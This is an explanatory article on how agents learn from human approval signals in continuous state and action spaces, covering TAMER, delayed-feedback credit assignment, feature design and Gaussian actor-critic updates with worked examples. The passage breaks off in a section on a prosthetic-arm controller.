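# Learning from human feedback in continuous state and action spaces: how a trainer's reward signal is approximated

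## Human feedback as a training signal, and what continuous spaces change

In learning from human feedback, a person trains a computer program by judging its behaviour. The program, or agent, acts step by step in a game, a simulation or a robot's body. The person, or trainer, watches and signals approval or disapproval, for instance with two keys on a keyboard, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more approval. This signal, called evaluative feedback, is a number that rates recent behaviour without indicating what the agent should have done instead.

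A trainer who finds a task too difficult to demonstrate can usually still recognise good behaviour, as *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) points out, and feedback can take an agent past the level that the trainer could demonstrate. Nobody has to write a formula for success either. But giving feedback takes the trainer's time. A person who presses a key every two seconds for half an hour produces 900 signals, whereas Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, let their agents practise simulated physics tasks for up to 2.5 million steps each, with a programmed score at every step.

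Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, formulated the problem in a way that later work has mostly kept. The agent receives a sequence of state descriptions s₁, s₂, … and must choose an action at each. It also occasionally receives a positive or negative number h that correlates with the trainer's assessment of the last few states and actions. The agent must use these numbers to perform as well as it can, without access to the trainer's measure of good performance.

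### A car in a valley

In one standard test task, for example, a car stands at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly. It has to back up the left slope first, then rock back and forth until it has enough speed.

In the version that Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* documents (Gymnasium is a library of such tasks), the state, meaning the information on which the agent bases its choice, consists of two numbers: a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. The action is a force between −1 (full power to the left) and 1 (full power to the right). Two equations give the next state:

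velocity′ = velocity + 0.0015 · force − 0.0025 · cos(3 · position)

position′ = position + velocity′

The car starts at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4, and the goal is at 0.45. The engine contributes at most 0.0015 per step, while the slope can pull back with up to 0.0025. Between positions of about −0.31 and 0.31, the slope's pull is stronger than the engine at full power, so a car without momentum cannot cross that stretch.

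A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The policy "always push right" fails here, but "push in the direction the car is already moving" produces the rocking.

Ordinary reinforcement learning judges a policy by an environment reward, a number that the task itself computes at each step. For the car, Gymnasium subtracts 0.1 times the square of the force at every step and adds 100 on arrival. The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards in which each later reward counts for less:

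G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a policy that pushes at full power throughout and arrives on its 100th step earns 100 · 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37.0, for arriving and loses about 6.3 for fuel, so its return is 30.6. With γ = 0, only the current step's reward counts. Every push then scores below zero and standing still scores zero, so the agent does best by staying at the bottom of the valley forever.

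The value function V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows its policy. For the car above, V is 30.6 at the start. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes any action a and then follows its policy. The advantage is the difference between the two, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If one push against the motion would delay the car and reduce its return to 29.0, that push has an advantage of −1.6.

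Agents have to estimate these quantities from experience, and most do so with the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The temporal-difference error δ is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′, minus the old estimate for the current state. If the estimates for the car are exact, 30.63 now and 31.04 one step later, then δ = −0.1 + 0.99 · 31.04 − 30.63, which is zero up to rounding. If the car instead lands in a state with an estimated value of 32, δ is about 0.95, and the action has turned out better than estimated. Van Hasselt states in *Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* that, under some assumptions and with actions drawn from the current policy, δ is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. Training V towards r + γV(s′) is called bootstrapping because the target contains another estimate by the same learner, so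 an error in one estimate can spread to others.

Many agents learn two functions, an actor and a critic. The actor is a parameterised policy that takes the state and outputs an action, here a force. The critic is a function, often V or Q, whose estimates are used to improve the actor. A typical actor-critic method makes the action just taken more likely in that state when δ is positive and less likely when δ is negative.

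### From key presses to a function

Without the programmed reward, the agent has to learn to control the car from a person pressing two keys. Knox and Stone write this problem as MDP\R, a Markov decision process (the standard model, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action) without its reward function R.

Knox and Stone argue against treating the key presses as a substitute reward and proceeding as before, because a trainer's judgement already takes account of what will follow. A sensible trainer approves when the car backs up the left slope, away from the goal, because the trainer can see it is gathering height for the run-up. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), on robotic manipulation, draws the same contrast with the standard reward and compares learning from such feedback to fitting the action-value function of the best policy directly. On this view, the agent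 can choose the action with the best predicted immediate feedback, without adding up future feedback. This is myopic learning and corresponds to γ = 0. That setting leaves the car stranded under Gymnasium's reward but can get it up the hill under a trainer's, provided that the trainer looks ahead.

The usual assumption is that the trainer's signals come from a function H : S × A → ℝ, where S is the set of states and A the set of actions. *Deep TAMER* (2017) describes H as hidden, which is reasonable because the agent sees only scattered, noisy samples of it, usually a little late. Deciding which earlier states and actions a late signal refers to is the problem of credit assignment. To predict feedback, the agent learns an estimate of H, written Ĥ. In the simplest form of TAMER, the framework that Knox and Stone introduced, the agent fits Ĥ and then takes the action that maximises it.

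Fitting Ĥ is supervised learning, that is, learning from examples with known answers. Each signal h, once the agent has matched it to a state s and an action a, is one example. The agent adjusts the parameters w of Ĥ so as to reduce the squared error (h − Ĥ(s, a))², summed over the examples. In a linear model, Ĥ(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ is a list of features, numbers that describe the state and action. After each signal the agent moves the weights a small step against the error:

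w ← w + α (h − w · φ) φ

The step size α sets how far each update moves the weights. Suppose all weights are zero, α is 0.5, and the trainer sends +1 for an action with features (0.8, 0.3, 0). The weights become (0.4, 0.15, 0), and the prediction for that state and action rises from 0 to 0.365. The prediction for a nearby case with features (0.6, 0.5, 0), which the trainer has never judged, rises to 0.315. The prediction for a distant case with features (0, 0.1, 0.9) rises only to 0.015. A single key press therefore also changes the predictions for similar states and actions, and the features determine how widely the change spreads.

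The features also determine what the model can express. Suppose the car's agent uses the raw position x, velocity v and force f as its features, so that Ĥ = w₁x + w₂v + w₃f. Whatever the weights, the force that maximises Ĥ is the same in every state, full right if w₃ is positive and full left if it is negative. Feedback therefore cannot teach this model to rock the car unless someone thinks to add a feature such as the product v · f. With a positive weight on that feature and w₃ near zero, the best force takes the sign of the velocity, which is the rocking policy.

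A neural network reduces this dependence by learning its own features from the raw state or from images. Training still minimises the squared error, but the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, is now computed through several layers of weights. According to van Hasselt, non-linear models usually approximate an unknown function more closely than linear models given the same inputs, but there are weaker theoretical guarantees that learning will converge. Both kinds of model are function approximators, parameterised functions that the agent fits to examples and then applies to inputs it has not seen.

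Ĥ does not have to match H in size. Knox and Stone ask only that it rank actions correctly in each state:

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) ⇔ H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

A model whose predictions are all half as large as they should be leads to the same behaviour as a perfect one.

### Continuous states: too few judgements to go round

If the task had twenty states and three actions, the agent could store the trainer's average feedback for each state and action in a table with sixty entries, and it wouldn't need to approximate the trainer's reward signal. But the car's position and velocity are real numbers, so the car will almost never be in exactly the same state twice.

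Dividing a continuous space into a grid makes a table possible, but the table soon has too many entries for a trainer to fill. With 20 cells per dimension, the car's two-dimensional state has 400 cells. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, an older variant, has three actions (push left, push right or coast), which brings the table to 1,200 entries, more than a trainer could fill with a thousand signals. Balancing a pole on a moving cart involves a four-dimensional state (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), which has 160,000 cells at the same resolution. Actions can have several dimensions too. A robot arm with seven joints, for example, needs a value for each joint at every step.

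| Grid | Cells | Largest share that 1,000 signals can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Two state dimensions, 20 cells each | 400 | all |
| Four state dimensions, 20 cells each | 160,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven joints, 3 levels each | 2,187 | 46% |
| Seven joints, 11 levels each | 19,487,171 | 0.005% |

These shares are upper bounds, because they assume that every signal falls in a different cell. The trainer can judge only what the agent does, and the agent spends much of its time in a few places. For the seven joints, the table also leaves out the state, although a real policy would need a grid of actions for every cell of the state grid.

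A coarser grid instead groups together states that need different actions. If the car's velocity range is divided into five cells, the middle one runs from −0.014 to 0.014, so a car rolling slowly left shares an entry with one rolling slowly right. The trainer wants opposite pushes in these two states, so the feedback for them cancels out. Van Hasselt gives a simpler example, a line on which the best policy is to hop between −1 and 1. If both points fall in one cell, the agent cannot tell which way to hop. A grid's predictions also jump at cell boundaries, so a tiny change of state can change the estimate abruptly.

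Overlapping features reduce both problems. Tile coding lays several grids over the same space, each with different boundaries. A state activates one cell in each grid, and the combination locates it more precisely. Gaussian features, which Knox and Stone used for the car, are largest at a centre and fade smoothly with distance from it. Overlapping features also create a smaller problem, because the effective step is α times the sum of the squared features. This is why the prediction in the worked example above rose by 0.365 instead of 0.5. With tile coding, that sum equals the number of grids, so an agent with ten grids and a step size of 0.2 changes its prediction by twice the error, and its weights can grow without limit. Van Hasselt's remedy is to divide the step size by that sum.

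All these methods apply a trainer's judgement of one state to other states. Designers have to guess where the trainer would want that judgement to apply when they choose the features or network, before the trainer first presses a key.

### Continuous actions: a search at every step

When only the states are continuous, choosing an action is still easy, because the agent knows its current state and only has to evaluate Ĥ there for each action. In the older version of Mountain Car, it computes three predictions, say 0.4 for left, −0.2 for coasting and −0.6 for right, and takes the largest. With a continuous force, the agent can't compare every possible action this way. Bista (2026) makes the same distinction in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explaining that continuous states rule out a finite table, while continuous actions turn a maximum over a list into an optimisation problem. According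 to *Learning via human feedback in continuous state and action spaces*, which proposed an extension to both continuous states and continuous actions, the early TAMER methods were designed for discrete problems or for continuous states with discrete actions.

The shape of Ĥ determines how hard the search is. If Ĥ is linear in the force, as in the rocking example, the best force is always one of the two extremes, and the agent can never learn to push gently. If Ĥ also includes a term that falls with the square of the force, it has a single peak, which a short formula can locate. A neural network that takes the action as an input can have many peaks in many dimensions, and no formula finds the highest. Lillicrap and colleagues judged a new optimisation at every time step too slow to be practical with large networks of this kind.

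Evaluating every combination of a fixed list of force levels quickly becomes impractical as the number of joints grows. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of a seven-joint arm. Even three levels per joint (full force in either direction, or none) make 2,187 combinations. With 11 levels there are over 19 million, and a computer that evaluated ten million predictions per second would need about two seconds for each decision. A list also discards the information that a force of 0.5 is close to 0.6 and probably deserves similar feedback.

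Choosing the action that maximises Ĥ also requires Ĥ to be accurate. Suppose that the trainer's approval falls off around the best force b as H = 1 − (f − b)², and that Ĥ is nowhere wrong by more than ε. Then the force that maximises Ĥ lies within √(2ε) of b. For ε = 0.02 that is a distance of 0.2, a tenth of the car's whole range, though the loss in approval is at most 0.04. But a model trained on a few hundred examples is unlikely to be this accurate everywhere. Ĥ is reliable near actions that the agent has tried and the trainer has judged, while a search over all actions tends to select an untried action that Ĥ overrates. van Hasselt describes a related effect in Q-learning, a method that learns action values, where the maximum over noisy estimates tends to exceed the true maximum. A human trainer, unlike a fixed data set, can correct the error by disapproving when the agent performs the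 overrated action, though each correction uses up some of the thousand signals.

### Three questions for any method

Methods differ in how they interpret a trainer's rating, and the interpretation determines whether the agent may act myopically or has to add up feedback over time. *APPLE* (2021), a work on robot navigation, notes that some methods treat the rating as a reward, others as the value of the behaviour if the agent goes on to act as the trainer wishes, and others as an advantage over what the trainer currently expects of the agent. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues for the advantage. *CueLearner* (2025) has the trainer give a direction in which the action should change instead of a rating.

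An agent can represent what it has learned with hand-made features or a neural network. Hand-made features that suit the task help the agent learn more from each signal, but unsuitable ones may make the task unlearnable. A neural network requires less foresight from the designer but usually needs more data, which is what a trainer is least able to provide.

To get an action from the representation, the agent can restrict Ĥ to a shape whose maximum is easy to find, search for the maximum at every step, or train an actor that outputs an action directly. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists never having to compute the maximum over actions as one advantage of methods that adjust a policy directly. An actor moves the search from decision time to training, where its parameters must also be learned from the same few hundred key presses.

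## The first feedback models, 2008 to 2010: continuous states, a finite list of actions

Knox and Stone (2008) introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Earlier programs, such as Cobot, a software agent in the online world LambdaMOO, had treated people's feedback as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. A TAMER agent instead fits Ĥ, an estimate of the trainer's feedback, and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Knox and Stone's first task was Tetris. Within about a year they had moved on to the car in the valley, which has a continuous position and velocity but only three actions.

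### One pass through the loop

In both tasks Ĥ was a linear model, w · φ(s, a). At every time step, the agent

1. reads h, the feedback that the trainer has given since the previous step;
2. if h is not zero, moves the weights to reduce the error in its prediction for the action it last took;
3. observes the new state and computes w · φ(s, a) for every action on its list;
4. takes the action with the largest prediction and stores that action's features for the next update.

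The agent skips the update when h is zero because silence is ambiguous. The trainer may be looking away, or may be satisfied and have stopped giving feedback. An agent that counted silence as a rating of zero would soon lose what it had learned. For an action with features (0.6, 0.6) and a step size of 0.5, each silent step would remove 36% of the prediction. After seven steps, about one second for the car, less than 5% would remain.

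### Why the agent treats feedback as a label

Knox and Stone treat each signal as a label on recent behaviour because the trainer already considers later consequences when judging it. In checkers, where the environment reward is usually zero until the game ends, a trainer can object to a bad move immediately, even if the move loses no piece. They argue that H already defines a policy, so running a reinforcement learning algorithm on top of it would be unnecessary computation.

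Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, add technical reasons for keeping the trainer's signal separate from the environment reward. A key press comes late, so it depends on earlier states and actions, whereas the reward in a Markov decision process may depend only on the current step. Trainers also change their standards, while the reward function is fixed. And if the agent adds the two signals, someone has to decide how much reward a key press counts for, for each task and probably for each trainer. They offered these arguments as conjectures and had not tested them experimentally.

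They reported that the agent did not learn appreciably when they modelled feedback as a function of the state alone. Such a model has to rank all the states correctly, and the agent also has to predict which state each action leads to. With H(s, a), the trainer only has to make the best action in each state score highest.

Acting on labels also has a drawback. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) point out in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* that a myopic agent must learn the correct action in every context, such as which way to turn at a given corner. An agent that added up future feedback could learn from praise for reaching the goal. If a trainer approves only when the car reaches the top, a TAMER agent will learn about the last few pushes but nothing about backing up the other slope.

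Small update steps and short training leave Ĥ's predictions smaller than the trainer's actual signals, but this does not matter because Ĥ only has to rank the actions in each state as H does. However, the update reduces squared error, and a lower error does not guarantee a correct ranking. If H is 0.5 for one action and 0.4 for another, predictions of 0.25 and 0.20 lead to the right choice with a total squared error of 0.1025, while predictions of 0.44 and 0.46 lead to the wrong one with an error of only 0.0072. Knox and his co-authors also observed that trainers usually accept any of a set of "good enough" policies, so in practice most do not require a correct ranking.

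### Late key presses

In Tetris the agent acted less than once per second, so trainers could rate individual moves. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, so by the time a trainer had seen an action, judged it and pressed a key, the car had taken several more.

Knox and Stone treat the delay as random, with a probability density f(x) over the number of seconds x between an event and the key press. A step that began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it receives the credit

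cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

A step's credit is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step, assuming that every signal refers to exactly one step, so the credits for each signal add up to 1. The researchers concede that this assumption will sometimes be wrong.

They drew on William Hockley's 1984 experiments for the shape of f. Hockley timed people as they searched a display and pressed a button, and a gamma distribution, which rises steeply and has a long tail, fits those times well. For the car they used a simpler uniform density between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, reasoning that nobody can respond in less than 0.2 seconds. The density's height is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the credit for a step is 2.5 times the step's overlap with that window.

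Suppose the car is rolling left. All weights are still zero, so the agent picks its pushes at random. It pushes left twice, which the trainer likes, and then right twice before the trainer's +1 arrives. In this example the state has two features, and each action has its own copy of them, so the first two numbers below belong to pushing left and the last two to pushing right.

| Seconds before the key press | Overlap with the window | Credit | Push | Features |
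|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 | right | (0, 0, 0.2, 0.9) |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 | right | (0, 0, 0.4, 0.8) |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 | left | (0.6, 0.6, 0, 0) |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 | left | (0.8, 0.4, 0, 0) |

The agent multiplies each step's features by its credit and adds the results, which gives (0.525, 0.375, 0.1, 0.2). It then makes one ordinary update with this sum. The prediction was 0, so the error is 1, and with α = 0.5 the new weights are (0.2625, 0.1875, 0.05, 0.1). In the state where the car made its second left push, Ĥ is now 0.27 for pushing left and 0.09 for pushing right.

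Without credit assignment, the whole signal would have gone to the latest step. The weights would have been (0, 0, 0.1, 0.45), and in the same state Ĥ would have been 0 for left and 0.33 for right. The agent would have learned from the trainer's approval to prefer right, the opposite of what the trainer meant.

The push to the right still wrongly gained 0.09. The agent cannot tell from one signal which step in the window the trainer meant, so it depends on later signals whose windows contain the two actions in different proportions. A wider window is less likely to miss the step the trainer had in mind, but it spreads the credit over more steps. With the 0.2 to 0.8 second window that Knox and his colleagues later used on a robot, the car's credit would be spread over five steps, with no step getting more than a quarter.

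Any window of this kind also assigns all the credit to past actions. Knox and colleagues suspected that people rate what they expect an agent to do as well as what it has done, as when an owner shouts "No!" at a dog that is only staring at a cupcake. They cited an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 15 of 18 people gave positive feedback about a bowl or tray that the agent was facing but had never handled. The early TAMER agents could not credit such feedback to a future action.

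### Exploring by punishment

Knox and Stone found that an agent explored enough in both of their tasks even when it always took the action with the highest predicted feedback. It could avoid getting stuck on its first success because a trainer who dislikes an action can push its prediction below another's.

After the update above, Ĥ in one state was 0.27 for left, 0.09 for right and 0 for coasting. If the trainer now sends −1 for a left push in that state, and all of the credit goes to that push, the prediction for left falls to −0.19 and the agent pushes right next time. If the trainer punishes that as well, the prediction for right falls to −0.30 and the agent coasts, so two key presses have taken it through all three actions.

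A trainer who doesn't realise that a better action exists will approve of a mediocre one, and the agent will keep repeating it. For such cases, Knox and Stone recommend choosing actions non-greedily. In the example, the finite list has three actions that share no weights, so punishing one doesn't change the predicted reward for the others. If the force were continuous and similar forces shared features, the same key press would lower the predicted reward for a whole range of forces, and the agent's next choice would depend largely on where that range ended.

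### How far one judgement spreads

The Gaussian features that Knox and Stone used for the car, also called radial basis functions, each have a centre cᵢ in the plane of position and velocity:

φᵢ(s) = exp(−‖s − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The feature is 1 at its centre, 0.61 one σ away and 0.14 two σ away. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes a separate grid of these features for each of the three actions.

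After an update in state s, the prediction for the same action in another state s′ changes by

α · error · Σᵢ φᵢ(s) φᵢ(s′)

If the centres lie close together, this sum is proportional to exp(−d²/4σ²), where d is the distance between the two states. A state 2σ away therefore receives 37% of the change, and a state 4σ away receives 2%.

If σ is a tenth of the range in each dimension, 16 well-placed judgements per action, 48 in all, would put every state within two σ of a judgement. The table with 20 cells per dimension had 1,200 entries to fill. This saving lets a person train the car in minutes, and it is justified as long as the trainer would want similar pushes in similar states.

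That fails around zero velocity, as it did with the coarse grid. A car rolling left at 0.01 and one rolling right at 0.01 need opposite pushes, but their velocities differ by only 0.02, or 1.4 σ, in a range of 0.14. When the trainer approves of a left push in the first state, the prediction for a left push in the second rises by 60% as much, and the trainer has to give further signals to undo this. Making σ four times smaller removes almost all of this effect, but raises the number of judgements needed to cover the space from 48 to 768. A single width for the whole space will be either too wide near the point where the correct push changes direction or needlessly narrow elsewhere.

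Knox and Stone combined a trained Ĥ with environment reward by giving the whole of Ĥ to a reinforcement learner as one extra feature. The agent did consistently worse with this feature than without it. They thought a plausible reason was that every change to the feature's weight altered the estimates for all states and actions at once.

By 2011 the group had dropped the linear model for the car. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) predicted feedback for each action separately from the k most similar rated states, with k equal to the square root of the number of samples. This is the nearest tenth of 100 samples but the nearest twentieth of 400, so each rating affects a smaller range of states as ratings accumulate. The robot of 2013 used the same rule but shrank each neighbour's rating towards zero in proportion to its distance, so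 that a few harsh early ratings would not make the robot avoid an action everywhere.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

In Tetris, a subroutine listed the possible final placements for each falling piece, and the agent chose one instead of steering the piece. Knox and Stone described the board with 22 features, including the column heights and the number of holes, and represented each placement by how it would change those features. They noted that this representation could capture a continuous action just as well, but their agent still had to go through a list to choose an action.

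Nine people trained Tetris agents with TAMER, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. The closest published method that also learned incrementally had needed 120 games to reach about 50 lines. But methods that search directly for a good policy had reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought their agent would not improve further. Knox and Stone suspected that the agents were limited by the constant step size, or by features that were rich enough to express a good policy but not to predict feedback. Their 2010 demonstration paper, *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, described an improved agent as "anecdotally five to ten times" better.

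Those rival scores came from other researchers' publications. The Mountain Car study of 2009 is a fairer test, because Knox and Stone ran both kinds of agent themselves with the same features. Its 19 trainers watched the car on a screen and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. They knew the aim was to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, but nothing about the features or the learning algorithm. Each trainer taught three agents, with 20 episodes (attempts to reach the goal) per agent. The first agent was practice, and the results combine the second and third. A good policy reaches the goal within about 120 steps, or 18 seconds, so 20 good episodes take around six minutes.

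The comparison agents used Sarsa(λ), which learns action values from the environment reward, here −1 per step. Sarsa bootstraps by moving Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action, and λ controls how much each error also changes the estimates for earlier steps. Knox and Stone tuned one agent, Sarsa-3, for the highest total reward after three episodes and another, Sarsa-20, for the highest after twenty.

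On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat Sarsa-3. They beat Sarsa-20 for the first five episodes and were about level with it after that, and their total over the 20 episodes was better than either's. The trainers had already done a practice run, and Sarsa's tuning had tried at least fifty rounds of parameter values on the task, though its learning curves exclude those trials. Since the features were the same, the early lead must come from the feedback and how the agent used it.

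Agents taught by the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. The algorithm and features were identical, so the quality of the feedback limited what the agents learned. The size of the gap is less certain. Knox and Stone picked the best and worst trainers by their scores over all three runs, including the two in the results, so some of the difference is luck. The four trainers without a background in computing did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better, so such a background does not explain the difference.

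In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone took two of the 19 trained models, one from a middling trainer and one from the best, and tried eight ways of combining each with Sarsa over 500 episodes. Several combinations earned more total reward than following the middling trainer's Ĥ alone, but only two earned more than following the best trainer's Ĥ alone.

### Rising standards

A trainer's standards may also change during a session. Knox and colleagues described someone teaching a dog to jump and touch a circle on a wall. At first the owner rewards the dog for going near the wall, later only for touching it, and then for touching it higher up, so the same behaviour earns less reward as the dog improves. They conjectured that H changes in this way, and cited Cobot, whose users gave it less and less feedback even as it learned behaviour they preferred. This is weak evidence, because the users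 may have lost interest. Researchers tested the idea directly only later.

The conjecture nevertheless shaped the design. TAMER's designers wanted a learner that gives recent signals more weight, and a constant step size does this. With features (0.6, 0.6) and α = 0.5, each new signal reduces the influence of earlier ones in that state by 36%, so after five signals an old judgement keeps about 11% of its effect. But the estimate never settles, and a mistaken key press moves it as far late in training as early on. Old judgements also fade only where new ones arrive, so in a continuous state space the agent may still act on the trainer's early leniency in regions the trainer has not judged since.

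## Actor-critic methods for continuous actions, 2011 to 2013

The first TAMER agents predicted the trainer's reward for each of three pushes and chose the push with the highest prediction. An agent can't compare every option this way when a car's engine accepts any force between −1 and 1, so around 2011 researchers borrowed an older technique from reinforcement learning. They gave the agent an actor, which outputs the force directly, and used the trainer's feedback to adjust the actor's parameters. The agent then only has to learn whether its current force in a state should be higher or lower, without searching for the best one.

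### How an evaluation moves the actor

The usual actor for a continuous action is a Gaussian distribution. In each state the agent computes a mean μ = w · x(s), where x(s) is a list of the state's features and w is a list of their weights, and then draws its action from the distribution with that mean and standard deviation σ. The agent raises the mean if an action above it earns a good evaluation, and lowers the mean if that action earns a bad one.

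The exact rule follows from a short derivation. Write f(a) for the evaluation of action a and π(a) for the probability density with which the agent draws it. The agent wants to increase its average evaluation, J = ∫ π(a) f(a) da. Only π depends on the actor's parameters, and ∇π = π ∇log π, so

∇J = ∫ π(a) f(a) ∇log π(a) da

The right-hand side is the average of f(a) ∇log π(a) over the actions that the agent draws, so one drawn action gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The formula doesn't use the slope of f. This suits a human trainer, who can rate a force without knowing how the rating would change if the force were slightly larger.

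For a Gaussian, log π(a) is −(a − μ)²/2σ² − log σ plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². The update is then

w ← w + α f(a) · (a − μ)/σ² · x(s)

Suppose a state has one active feature with the value 1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The agent draws a force of 0.8, the evaluation is +0.5 and the step size α is 0.1. The mean rises by 0.1 · 0.5 · 0.8, to 0.04. An evaluation of −0.5 would have lowered it to −0.04.

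The agent can learn σ in the same way. It can compute σ as exp(u · x(s)), where u is a second set of weights, so that σ is always positive. The derivative of log π with respect to log σ is (a − μ)²/σ² − 1. In the example this is −0.36, so log σ falls by 0.018 and σ goes from 1 to 0.982. Approval narrows the agent's exploration if the action was within one standard deviation of the mean and widens it if the action was further out, and disapproval does the reverse.

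To choose an action, the agent computes one weighted sum for the mean of a Gaussian and another for its standard deviation σ, then draws at random. The seven-joint arm requires these steps once per joint, whereas a grid with 11 levels per joint required over 19 million predictions. But a single evaluation is a poor guide to which way to move the mean. Suppose the trainer's approval of a force a is 1 − (a − 0.6)², which is highest at a = 0.6, and the agent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gradient estimates then average 1.2, which moves the mean towards the best force, but individual estimates have a standard deviation of 3.8, and about one update in five moves the mean the wrong way.

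Evaluations that are all positive make this much worse. Suppose that a trainer rates actions from 0 to 10, giving 6 to a force of 0.8 and 5 to a force of −0.8. With the same settings as before, and both updates starting from a mean of 0, the first rating moves the mean by +0.48 and the second by −0.40. The sum, +0.08, is in the right direction, but each update moved the mean a long way towards whichever action the agent had tried. The two ratings also cut σ from 1 to 0.67, although the trainer expressed only a mild preference.

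Subtracting a baseline, a number that may depend on the state but not on the action, fixes this. With a baseline of 5.5, the ratings become +0.5 and −0.5. Each moves the mean by +0.04, for the same total of 0.08, and σ ends at its starting value. Subtracting a baseline never changes the average gradient, because (a − μ)/σ² averages zero over the agent's own actions. The critic's estimate V(s) is a natural baseline. The temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), already subtracts V(s), so many actor-critic methods use δ as f(a).

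### A prosthetic arm trained with key presses

*Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) used a human trainer's signal in this scheme. A myoelectric prosthesis is an artificial limb that responds to the electrical activity of its user's muscles. New users often need repeated calibration by physiotherapists, and most cannot improve the controller themselves outside the clinic. The researchers wanted a controller that users could teach by approving or disapproving of what the limb did.

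They tested the idea on a simulated arm. One able-bodied person wore electrodes over the biceps, the triceps and the muscles that bend and straighten the wrist, and reached, relaxed or retracted the arm on cue every ten seconds. The team recorded about five minutes of signals for training and another five on a different day for testing. The agent had to use these signals to move the simulated wrist and elbow into the matching posture. It chose an angular velocity for each joint, on a scale from −1023 to 1023, for every 5 milliseconds of recording.

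The state consisted of four numbers: the two joint angles, the difference between the biceps and triceps signals, and the difference between the two wrist signals. Pilarski and colleagues turned these into features by tile coding, with 25 offset grids at each of four resolutions (5, 8, 12 and 20 cells per dimension). This gives 25 · (5⁴ + 8⁴ + 12⁴ + 20⁴) cells plus one feature that is always on, for a total of 4,636,426 features. Each feature has its own weight, but only 101 are active in any state (one cell per grid plus the constant feature), so an update is fast even on a laptop.

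Mixing resolutions partly solves the problem that a single Gaussian feature width caused for the car. Two states that share cells in the two coarser sets of grids, but not in the finer ones, have 51 of their 101 features in common, so a judgement of one changes the prediction for the other about half as much as it changes the prediction for the first. If the trainer wants different behaviour in the two states, later signals can correct the prediction through the fine cells. The designer no longer has to pick one distance over which judgements should spread. However, the fine cells learn only where the arm goes, so most of the 4.6 million weights cannot have received a signal in 300,000 training steps.

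The critic learned V(s) as a weighted sum of the same features, with the trainer's signal as the reward r. Knox and Stone had argued against treating feedback as reward, but doing so made less difference here than it seems. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds, a signal half a second in the future counted for only 37% as much as an immediate one, so the agent's effective horizon was hardly longer than a person's reaction time.

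Pilarski and colleagues also left out the division by σ² in the update of the mean. Since σ started at 1023, dividing by its square would have made the first updates about a million times smaller. Without the division, a velocity 800 above the mean followed by a δ of 0.5 raises the mean in that state by 4. A year later, Degris, Pilarski and Sutton (2012) compared several incremental actor-critic methods for continuous actions and found that one way of rescaling the gradient could significantly improve performance.

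The trainer watched a three-dimensional model of the arm with the target posture drawn over it, and could press keys to send rewards of +0.5 or −0.5. The agent first learned to control each joint alone for 100,000 steps, while the program moved the other joint through the correct motion, and then learned to control both. Training in stages sped up learning. It also made the trainer's work easier, because the trainer knew which joint a key press referred to. The full run of 300,000 steps covered 25 minutes of recorded muscle signals but took less than 10 minutes of the trainer's time.

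The trained arm stayed close to its targets for most of the evaluation period, on both the training recording and the recording from the other day. The actor learned to produce a burst of velocity when the muscle signals changed and then hold still. Its actions also became less random where the task was easier. σ fell from 1023 to below 1 for the relaxed posture, below 200 for reaching and below 400 for the retracted arm, where the movement was still jittery. In some postures the arm settled at a constant offset from the target, which the researchers attributed to what the trainer had been willing to accept.

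The demonstration used one person's muscle signals and a simulated arm, and the researchers published plots of the joint angles without an average error. They also trained an agent with a programmed reward, +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians of their targets and −0.5 otherwise. That agent also tracked the targets, after 750,000 steps. The researchers did not compare the two agents after equal amounts of training, so the results don't show whether the human signal taught the arm faster. The experiment showed that a few minutes of key presses can train an actor with two continuous outputs. Any TAMER agent of the time would have needed a list of velocities to choose from.

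### Why one key press had to last longer than one step

Training failed at first, when the trainer's signal counted only at the time step at which it arrived. The temporal-difference error δ stayed high, and neither the mean μ nor the standard deviation σ of the policy's action distribution converged.

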